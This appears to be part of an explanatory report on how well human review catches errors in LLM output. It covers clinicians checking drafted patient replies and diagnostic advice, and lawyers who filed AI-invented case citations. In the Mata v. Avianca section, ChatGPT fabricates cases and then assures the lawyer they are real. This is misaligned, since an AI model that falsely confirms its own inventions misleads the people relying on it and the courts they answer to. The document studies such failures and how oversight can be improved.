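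The oncologist saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear to the patient.

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' unaided replies. The drafts were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to offer general education and self-care advice. A physician who would have asked a patient to come in could end up sending advice on managing at home instead.

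Physicians agreed more on clinical content when they used the drafts (kappa 0.52) than when they wrote their own replies (kappa 0.10). Chen and colleagues see the greater consistency as a benefit but suspect the physicians adopted the model's assessment in place of their own. If so, one bad draft would lead several physicians to the same mistake, and a second reviewer who started from the same draft would add little.

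Clinicians have found less alarming rates of harm in other kinds of generated text. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from experiments with LLM-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent, with 44 per cent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average, though the average could hide a few dangerous errors.

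These ratings depend heavily on a shared scale. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models graded how much the same clinical details mattered and agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details. When two clinicians used that rubric to grade separate sets of findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones exactly and the rest were one step away. Written criteria may therefore improve the consistency of severity ratings more than a better model would.

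### Errors planted in drafts

Chen and colleagues' ratings estimate how many drafts are dangerous. To measure how many errors physicians catch, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies and had primary care physicians review them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, so about two thirds or more would have reached the patient. The physicians did about equally badly with false statements and omissions.

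Physicians may do better when finding errors is the whole task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians looked for specified types of error and flagged 57 of 100 drafts, while two versions of an LLM checker flagged 43 and 36. Each flag records one reader's judgement, so the higher count doesn't prove that the physicians were more accurate. But it suggests that clinicians read a draft differently when they are looking for mistakes than when they are trying to clear an inbox.

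### When the model suggests a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of diagnostic advice that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

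Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

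Those averages understate the effect of an error, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If that group matched the first group's 90.5 per cent on the three cases with sound advice, its average of 76.1 implies that it got about 62 per cent right on the three with flawed advice. A wrong recommendation would then have lowered accuracy by nearly 29 percentage points, even among trained physicians who were free to ignore it.

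In a larger study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an LLM assistant called CORA with passages from its sources, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The published counts imply that CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician was right at first, and in 31 of the 48 the physician kept the right answer. In the other 44, the physician was also wrong at first and never reached the right answer. Chanda and colleagues report a resistance rate of 31 out of 48, or 65 per cent. For a patient, the more relevant rate is 31 out of 92, or 34 per cent, because it makes no difference to the patient whether the physician abandoned a right answer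 or never had one. This is close to the rate Biro and colleagues found for drafted replies.

### What makes these errors hard to see

In three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors. The physicians in the Biro study did no worse on omissions than on false statements, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. LLM checkers, however, did much worse on omissions. Fox and colleagues had them score clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the checker gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50.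 A hospital can't assume that an automatic checker will pick up the omissions its physicians miss.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that LLMs tend to drop expressions of doubt when they rewrite clinical text, so that "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". The change is easy to miss because the new sentence reads well and names the same disease. But the next doctor may think the diagnosis is settled and not order the test that would have ruled pneumonia out.

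Some errors can't be detected without the patient's record. A draft that recommends ibuprofen for a sore knee gives ordinary advice unless the patient has kidney disease, and only a physician who knows the patient or opens the record will notice the problem. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, which write up consultations from the conversation. Two of the three produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. A reader who didn't know the consultation took place by phone couldn't detect this error from the wording. The largest group of failures in the audit was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

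It also matters when a clinician sees the AI's answer. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, use a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's university department, reports that when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, physicians' accuracy held steady but the public's fell by about 21 per cent. However, physicians who saw the tool's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, particularly when it came with an explanation. Every clinician who checks a drafted reply is in that position, because the draft is there before they have thought about the answer.

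### Judging first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious remedy, which is to make physicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. In a randomised trial with 70 American clinicians and a customised GPT-4, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who judged first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 per cent.

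This result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their model scored about as well alone as the clinicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. Judging first should help mainly when the advice is wrong, so it will barely change average scores when the model is good.

Review gives limited protection even when doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, where every physician did so, 17 of the 48 who were right when CORA was wrong gave up their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system that was not a chatbot. In 560 assessments, they corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 right ones after seeing its estimate. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but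 it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their design. When clinicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat, and the model appeared to drift towards those answers despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. The model's second opinion may therefore simply repeat the clinician's. Software can avoid this by generating the model's answer before the model receives the clinician's.

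If clinicians had to form their own judgment before seeing a drafted reply, the draft would lose much of its purpose. A lighter version, which none of these trials tested, would ask the clinician for one decision before the draft appears, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today. That would target the errors about urgency that the oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study considered most dangerous.

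### Explanations, sources and highlights

Developers often add reasons or references so that users can check an answer, but the evidence on whether reasons help is mixed. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of trials. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than an unaided group.

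When the model was wrong, the format of its answer strongly affected how often radiologists followed it. Those who saw a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation, adopted the wrong one about 25 to 31 per cent of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities adopted a wrong first item in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Such a list resembles good medical practice and may give the impression that someone has already weighed the alternatives.

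But the model also got different cases wrong in each format, between four and seven of the 20, so the radiologists did not all face the same errors. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Some of the benefit may have come from the model giving better advice rather than from the radiologists checking it better.

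Linked sources can mislead physicians. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept 23 of 25 answers if no passage seemed to support CORA, but only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed supported may have been harder to spot anyway. Still, OWASP recommends retrieval from trusted documents, and here passages about the right disease seem to have reassured physicians without proving the answer. A better interface would show whether the source establishes the specific claim.

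Highlighting doubtful passages has a related weakness. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The method is also weakest on confident hallucinations, where the model repeats the same false claim every time. The highlights would then draw a busy physician's attention away from the worst error in the draft.

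### Ratings from other models, checklists and training

A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gives the best evidence for any of the remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light that combined ratings from three LLMs of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

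The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general statement from that of the traffic light. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors and other models had no particular reason to share them. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so all three may give a green light to an error that ChatGPT makes on its own.

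Software-built checklists could help catch omissions. When Fox and colleagues had an LLM first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note, it flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2 per cent of the sound ones. The best of the eight ordinary checkers that gave scores flagged 8.3 and 6.5 per cent respectively. If a physician caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and the software independently caught 36.9 per cent, together they would catch 53 to 58 per cent. But they would probably miss many of the same ones, particularly where the note mentions the missing fact again under another heading. A reply to a patient usually has no transcript, so the list of facts would have to come from the patient's record.

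The first Qazi trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect physicians, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to work through with a chatbot. Diagnoses improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so a student's sense of having learned something from it did not indicate that their diagnosis had improved.

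Clinical experience helps more reliably, but it takes years to acquire. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

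### The measured rates in the formula

The definition of a catch varies between trials, so the table gives it beside each rate. The last column applies the formula to 100 serious errors when clinicians review every answer (r = 1). These counts are not broken down by severity, so the calculation assumes that physicians catch serious errors as often as other errors.

| Source | What counts as a catch | Detection rate (d) | Get through, of 100 |
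|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in Fox and colleagues | Physician catches a planted error in a drafted reply | 0.25–0.33 | 67–75 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Final answer is right although the model's was wrong | 0.34 | 66 |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | First-choice diagnosis is right despite flawed advice (inferred from averages) | 0.62 | 38 |
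| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five | Diagnosis differs from the model's wrong first item | 0.20–0.37 | 63–80 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning | Diagnosis differs from the model's wrong one | 0.69–0.75 | 25–31 |

The rates for the radiologists are generous, because a radiologist who rejects one wrong diagnosis may give another. For drafted replies, the figure from Biro and colleagues is the closest match. If it is combined with the 7.1 per cent of severe-harm ratings from Chen and colleagues, 1,000 drafts would contain 71 dangerous ones, and physicians would miss 47 to 53 of them. If clinicians used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts, as in New York, and those were no safer than the rest, about 14 of the drafts they used would be dangerous, and they would miss 9 or 10. Clinicians probably discard the worst drafts, which would lower that number, and newer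 models probably write fewer dangerous ones.

The formula leaves out one cost of review, which is that a reviewer can also spoil a correct answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 644 decisions, but the physician's final answer was wrong in 67 of them. If s is the share of right answers that reviewers spoil, and p now covers errors of every kind, then with every answer reviewed

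errors after review = N × [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × s]

CORA alone made 92 errors in 736 decisions, an error rate (p) of 0.125. If doctors correct 33.7 per cent of its errors (d = 0.337) but change 10.4 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones (s = 0.104), the estimated total rises to about 128. Review reduces errors only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × s. At these values of d and s, that requires the model to be wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

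This result is awkward for anyone who recommends human review as a safeguard, but it comes from exam questions that gave the model all the relevant facts. The physicians could not look anything up, and they had no patient who might have mentioned something the question left out. The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful, so a reviewer who introduced ten harmless errors while preventing one fatal one would score badly but still be worth having.

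### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments used written cases in which errors were far more common than in ordinary use, so the measured detection rates may be too high. A physician who catches one error when half the recommendations are wrong may become suspicious of the rest. In a clinic where one draft in a hundred is dangerous, weeks may pass between dangerous drafts, and the physician's attention is likely to fade.

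Other features of the experiments also lower the rates. Participants risk nothing by being wrong, don't know the patients and sometimes can't consult the references they would normally use. Dratsch and colleagues also made their first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that looked for signs that physicians had absorbed the chatbot's content. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's content wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about errors, since a few wrong facts would hardly change the general character of the notes.

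### Unaided doctors also make mistakes

A physician who follows a model's wrong diagnosis might have reached the same one alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they could not.

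Simply counting errors would therefore attribute 56 errors in 100 to the assistant, when about 39 would have happened without it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. But comparing against a baseline is the right design, because a detection rate without one overstates the harm the model does.

Diagnostic advice from an LLM often improves doctors' accuracy. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three rose from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent with the assistant. Both groups of clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study scored above the 75 per cent that clinicians scored with conventional resources alone. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that found no significant difference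 between those with access to an LLM and those without it. They scored 76 and 74 per cent respectively, while the LLM alone did much better than either group.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA. With its advice, they got 17 fewer answers right in the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong and 104 more right in the 644 where it was right. If physicians kept responding in the same way, they would be better off with the advice until it was wrong more than about 47 per cent of the time. In the first Qazi trial, the flawed advice was wrong in half the cases, which is close to that threshold. The trial shows that errors in the advice do damage, but because no group worked without advice, it can't show that the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT.

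The same comparison is harder to make for drafted replies. Without a draft, physicians write the message themselves, and the low agreement among the oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study shows how much those messages vary. To know whether drafting makes patients safer, researchers would need independent clinicians to rate the harm in replies that physicians wrote alone and replies that they edited from drafts, without knowing which were which.

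## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Invented cases reach judges even though checking a legal citation is simpler than checking a diagnosis. A lawyer with a good legal database can usually find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. Lawyers also have personal reasons to check, because a judge can fine them for breaking Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the document's legal claims. A qualified person is therefore responsible for every document a lawyer files, so triage recall is 1, as it was for drafted replies to patients.

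### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The research service at Schwartz's firm gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue his position and then to supply supporting cases, and it made them up.

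In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel described what each lawyer did next. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but did not open any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research. Schwartz looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told himself that ChatGPT must have found it somewhere and that it might be unpublished. Castel was unsure whether Schwartz made this search before the first filing or before a later one.

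On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they named seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The court couldn't find the cases either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, which attached excerpts of the "decisions" that ChatGPT had generated. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, so even a quick reading would have raised doubts.

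Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and could be found in the main legal databases. He did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT and were false until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's objection.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, but said he would have seen the case quite differently if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief. Invented cases are also hard to get rid of once in circulation. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage listed three of the fakes among the authorities in their own brief, though they noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

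### More than two thousand cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of similar cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

Willison (2025) found 116 cases in Charlotin's database in May 2025. By May 17, 2026, the database had 1,455. Vaquill, a software vendor, reports that it had 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. That is an increase of about five cases a day between May and October.

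Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found in October 2025 that most of the US cases involved people representing themselves, with no lawyer reviewing the filing. These people have no legal training and often no paid database, so their errors are weak evidence about professional review.

Charlotin sorts the errors by type, mainly fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, where the decision is real but doesn't say what the party claims. He counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*.

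Like OWASP's incident record, the database misses errors that nobody noticed and can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written material. Suppose lawyers filed 100,000 such documents in one year and courts reported hallucinations in 500. If lawyers filed a million the next year and courts reported 2,000, cases would quadruple while the reported rate fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. Judges and opponents may also be checking citations more closely than they did in 2023, which would raise the count even if lawyers had become more careful.

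The individual cases are more useful for judging human review, because the lawyers sometimes had to explain under oath what they had checked.

### Two firms and one outline

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a federal case in California, a brief passed through two law firms and nobody checked all of it. Jackie Lacey had sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle such disputes, and he asked both sides for short briefs.

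Trent Copeland of the firm Ellis George was the most senior lawyer on Lacey's team and was preparing for a trial in another case. He put together an outline with Google Gemini and two AI legal research tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and emailed it to his co-counsel at K&L Gates without mentioning AI.

Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who wrote the draft, verified the cases he found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked those. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave high-level comments and presumed someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland, whose firm took charge of the final version, assumed someone already had.

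To prevent this kind of error, K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using an AI research tool until they had completed training on it. But the block applied only to the firm's own computers, and the AI material arrived in an email from a trusted colleague outside the firm.

The two sides filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to challenge Lacey's citations before Wilner read them. He found the arguments persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the cases to learn more. He could not find one of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, and a long quotation attributed to another was not in that decision. He emailed Lacey's lawyers about both. About two hours later they sent a new version that fixed those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

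Keech later explained that he had thought the problem was limited to what Wilner had spotted and probably came from trouble with formatting and uploading. This was a second failure of review, and in some ways a worse one, because the lawyers had already been warned. Unlike a typing error, which can simply be corrected, an invented case casts doubt on everything else from the same source.

The rest came out only when Wilner ordered a sworn explanation and a personal check of every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the requests for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual. Lacey did not have to pay, but she lost her chance to get the documents through no fault of her own. Wilner wrote that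 he had almost included the invented material in a judicial order.

Adding reviewers can make review less reliable if each one relaxes because the others are there. Three people who each catch 60 per cent of errors independently will together catch about 94 per cent, but if each catches only 10 per cent, together they catch 27 per cent. The lawyers caught almost none of the citation errors in Copeland's outline before filing. Naming one person to check every citation, wherever it came from, probably would have helped, while adding a fourth lawyer to the email chain probably would not.

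### A firm with a written policy

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, already had clear rules on checking when it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on April 9, 2026, on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, Legal Cheek reports.

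In a letter to the judge on April 18, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and described the safeguards that should have stopped them. Before lawyers at the firm can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules, and the firm tracks whether they do. In the training, they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything" and are taught what happened to lawyers in earlier cases. The office manual also requires them to check every citation independently, but whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules.

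The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not a lawyer has used AI. That review missed the hallucinations, along with other errors that seem to have been ordinary human mistakes. This is more worrying than the broken AI policy, because a citation review should catch an invented case even if the reviewer doesn't know AI was involved. The firm did not name the people concerned or explain what they assumed. The reviewers may have been short of time on an emergency motion, or may have trusted the drafters as Vahedy trusted Copeland.

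The letter lists corrections to 42 paragraphs and footnotes across six documents, half of them in the motion. Many are small, such as a wrong page number, but Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These…’ Letter* (2026) notes that some of the quotations were not in the cases. Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, suspects that lawyers use a "slightly lighter red pen" when a machine has produced the whole draft. That would be a form of automation bias, though nobody has shown that it happened here. He recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them line by line, and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. This would work only if the second lawyer repeated the check instead of relying on the first.

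In all three cases, someone outside the legal team found the errors: Avianca's lawyers, Wilner and Boies Schiller Flexner. An opponent looks up the cases independently and hopes to find mistakes, while a colleague usually hopes the brief is ready. No opponent checks a doctor's reply to a patient. But by the time an outsider finds an error, it has already wasted other people's time and money, and the judge may have relied on it.

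### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Schwartz used a general chatbot that had no access to a case-law database. Legal research companies now sell tools that draw on real decisions through retrieval-augmented generation, one of the controls OWASP recommends. Some companies promised that this would eliminate hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and their colleagues (2024) tested these promises. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the results, which makes it harder to pick out convenient findings afterwards. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4, the general-purpose model they used for comparison, hallucinated more often.

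These rates of up to a third include not only invented cases but also answers that got the law wrong and answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. A company can therefore keep a promise of real citations while its tool still misleads the lawyer.

These rates are also per answer, and a brief usually draws on several answers. Suppose a lawyer uses ten, each with an independent 17 per cent chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. At 33 per cent per answer, it is about 98 per cent. Real research questions may be easier than the test questions, and the tools have had more than two years to improve, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cited the same range in June 2026, with a federal appeals court decision from that year as an example.

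*Lacey* is limited evidence against these tools because Copeland had also used Gemini and could not tell whether a research tool had produced the errors or he had introduced some of them when he copied out his notes.

### What an automatic citation check can find

Software can look up a citation much as a developer's tool can look up a package in a registry. It reads the volume, series and page number, finds the case at that location, and compares the names. A tool that only confirmed that the page existed would have approved ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese*, because the volume and page are real but belong to a different case from a different court.

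Other errors require more than a lookup:

| Type of error | Example | Does a lookup find it? | What else would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Booth v. Allstate*, in *Lacey* | Yes | An ordinary search by name |
| False quotation from a real case | *Aetna v. Superior Court*, in *Lacey* | No | Software that compares the quotation with the decision |
| Wrong page of a real case | *Wellpoint v. Superior Court*, in *Lacey* | No | Opening the decision at that page |
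| Real case that does not support the claim | Most of the real cases in *Mata* | No | Reading the decision |

Copeland's sworn list of ten corrections gives a rough idea of how common each kind of error was. Two entries are cases that do not exist, six involve wrong quotations or words that should not have been in quotation marks, and two are only wrong page numbers. Looking up each case would have found the two that do not exist. Software that also compared quotations with the decisions could have found up to eight of the ten errors. That would have been a large improvement on what the lawyers did, at very little cost.

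In *Mata*, Castel found that, apart from one case and part of another, the real decisions in the filing did not support the points for which the lawyers cited them. Schwartz had confirmed in his firm's research service that two of ChatGPT's cases existed. If software had removed every invented case, the filing would still have misstated the law, and a person would have had to read the remaining decisions to discover this.

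Automatic checks could also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Avianca's lawyers and Wilner became suspicious because they could not find the cases. If every case in a brief exists, a busy judge has less reason to open any of them. A lawyer who sees that the software has passed all the citations may assume it has also checked that the cases support the brief's claims. The display should show only that each case exists, and mark its support for the claim as unchecked until a named person has checked it.

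A failed lookup also has to stop the filing. Schwartz's lookup correctly failed, but he explained the result away. Some databases lack some real decisions, so a firm can't simply delete every citation that fails. But it can refuse to file until someone has obtained the decision from the court or another independent database. Asking the model again is no substitute, since ChatGPT confirmed citations it had made up. Lawyers can use existing reference checkers, such as Charlotin's PelAIkan and BriefCatch's RealityCheck, which Above the Law mentions.

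### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later he called that hope naive. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Copeland had read California's guidance for lawyers on generative AI before he sent his outline, and knew he had a duty to double-check his sources. Sullivan & Cromwell had taught its lawyers about the consequences in earlier cases before it filed invented citations itself.

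The penalties vary widely. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) describes *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a wage case in which the judge ordered the workers' lawyer to pay $250, struck out the motion to approve the settlement, and referred the lawyer to a disciplinary committee. A New York judge ended another lawyer's case and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

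The expected fine for filing unchecked citations may be less than the cost of checking them. Suppose a brief has 27 citations, each takes ten minutes to check properly, and the lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour. Checking them costs $2,250. If an unchecked brief has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $250. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest why losing the motion, the client or a professional reputation probably matters more than the fine. Wilner reasoned similarly when he threw out the briefs in *Lacey*, expecting that lawyers would avoid a shortcut that could lose their client a motion. But the client, who could not have checked the citations, bears much of the penalty.

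Rising numbers don't prove that sanctions have failed, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown and the numbers might be even higher without sanctions. Sanctions against lawyers can also do little about people who represent themselves, since they have no licence to lose and many have probably never heard of *Mata*.

Sanctions may have had more effect on what lawyers do after they are caught. Schwartz and LoDuca took ten weeks to admit that their citations were false. In *Lacey*, the lawyers quietly replaced the two citations that Wilner had questioned, then gave a full account four days later, when he ordered one. Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the judge within two days of its lead lawyer learning of the errors. Three cases are far too few to show a trend, but lawyers have good reason to confess quickly, since Castel so strongly emphasized the cover-up. A quick confession limits the damage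 from a false citation but does not make anyone more likely to check before filing. If lawyers expect leniency for an early apology, they might even become a little less careful.

Judges have not settled how to treat a reviewer who had little chance to review. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems fair, but if late delivery becomes an accepted excuse, firms will have less reason to send local lawyers a brief in time to read it.

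Some courts are making the duty to check more explicit. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one state's court rules under which a filing must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This is more specific than Rule 11 and might prompt a signer to ask who has looked up the cases. But it still relies on the signature, and LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true without having read any of the cases in it. A court could also ask for evidence of the check, such as a link to each decision in an official database. Copies supplied by the lawyers would not be enough, because when the court in *Mata* asked for copies, the lawyers sent the ones ChatGPT had written.

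## Hospital warnings and the overloaded reviewer

The lawyers in *Lacey* had 27 citations to check, and most of the doctors in the trials had a few dozen cases at most. An application that answers thousands of people a day can send its reviewers far more than they can read. Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. When a clinician orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and warns of allergies, wrong doses or dangerous combinations. The clinician changes the order or overrides the warning. The software logs each warning and response, so researchers can measure how clinicians respond as warnings increase.

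Most of this evidence predates LLMs, and the task is different because a drug warning points to a specific problem, while a person reviewing an LLM's answer has to find the problem first. But the way people behave when most of the items they see turn out not to matter should carry over. They pay less attention to warnings, which clinicians call alert fatigue, and may dismiss an important one along with the rest.

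### How often clinicians override warnings

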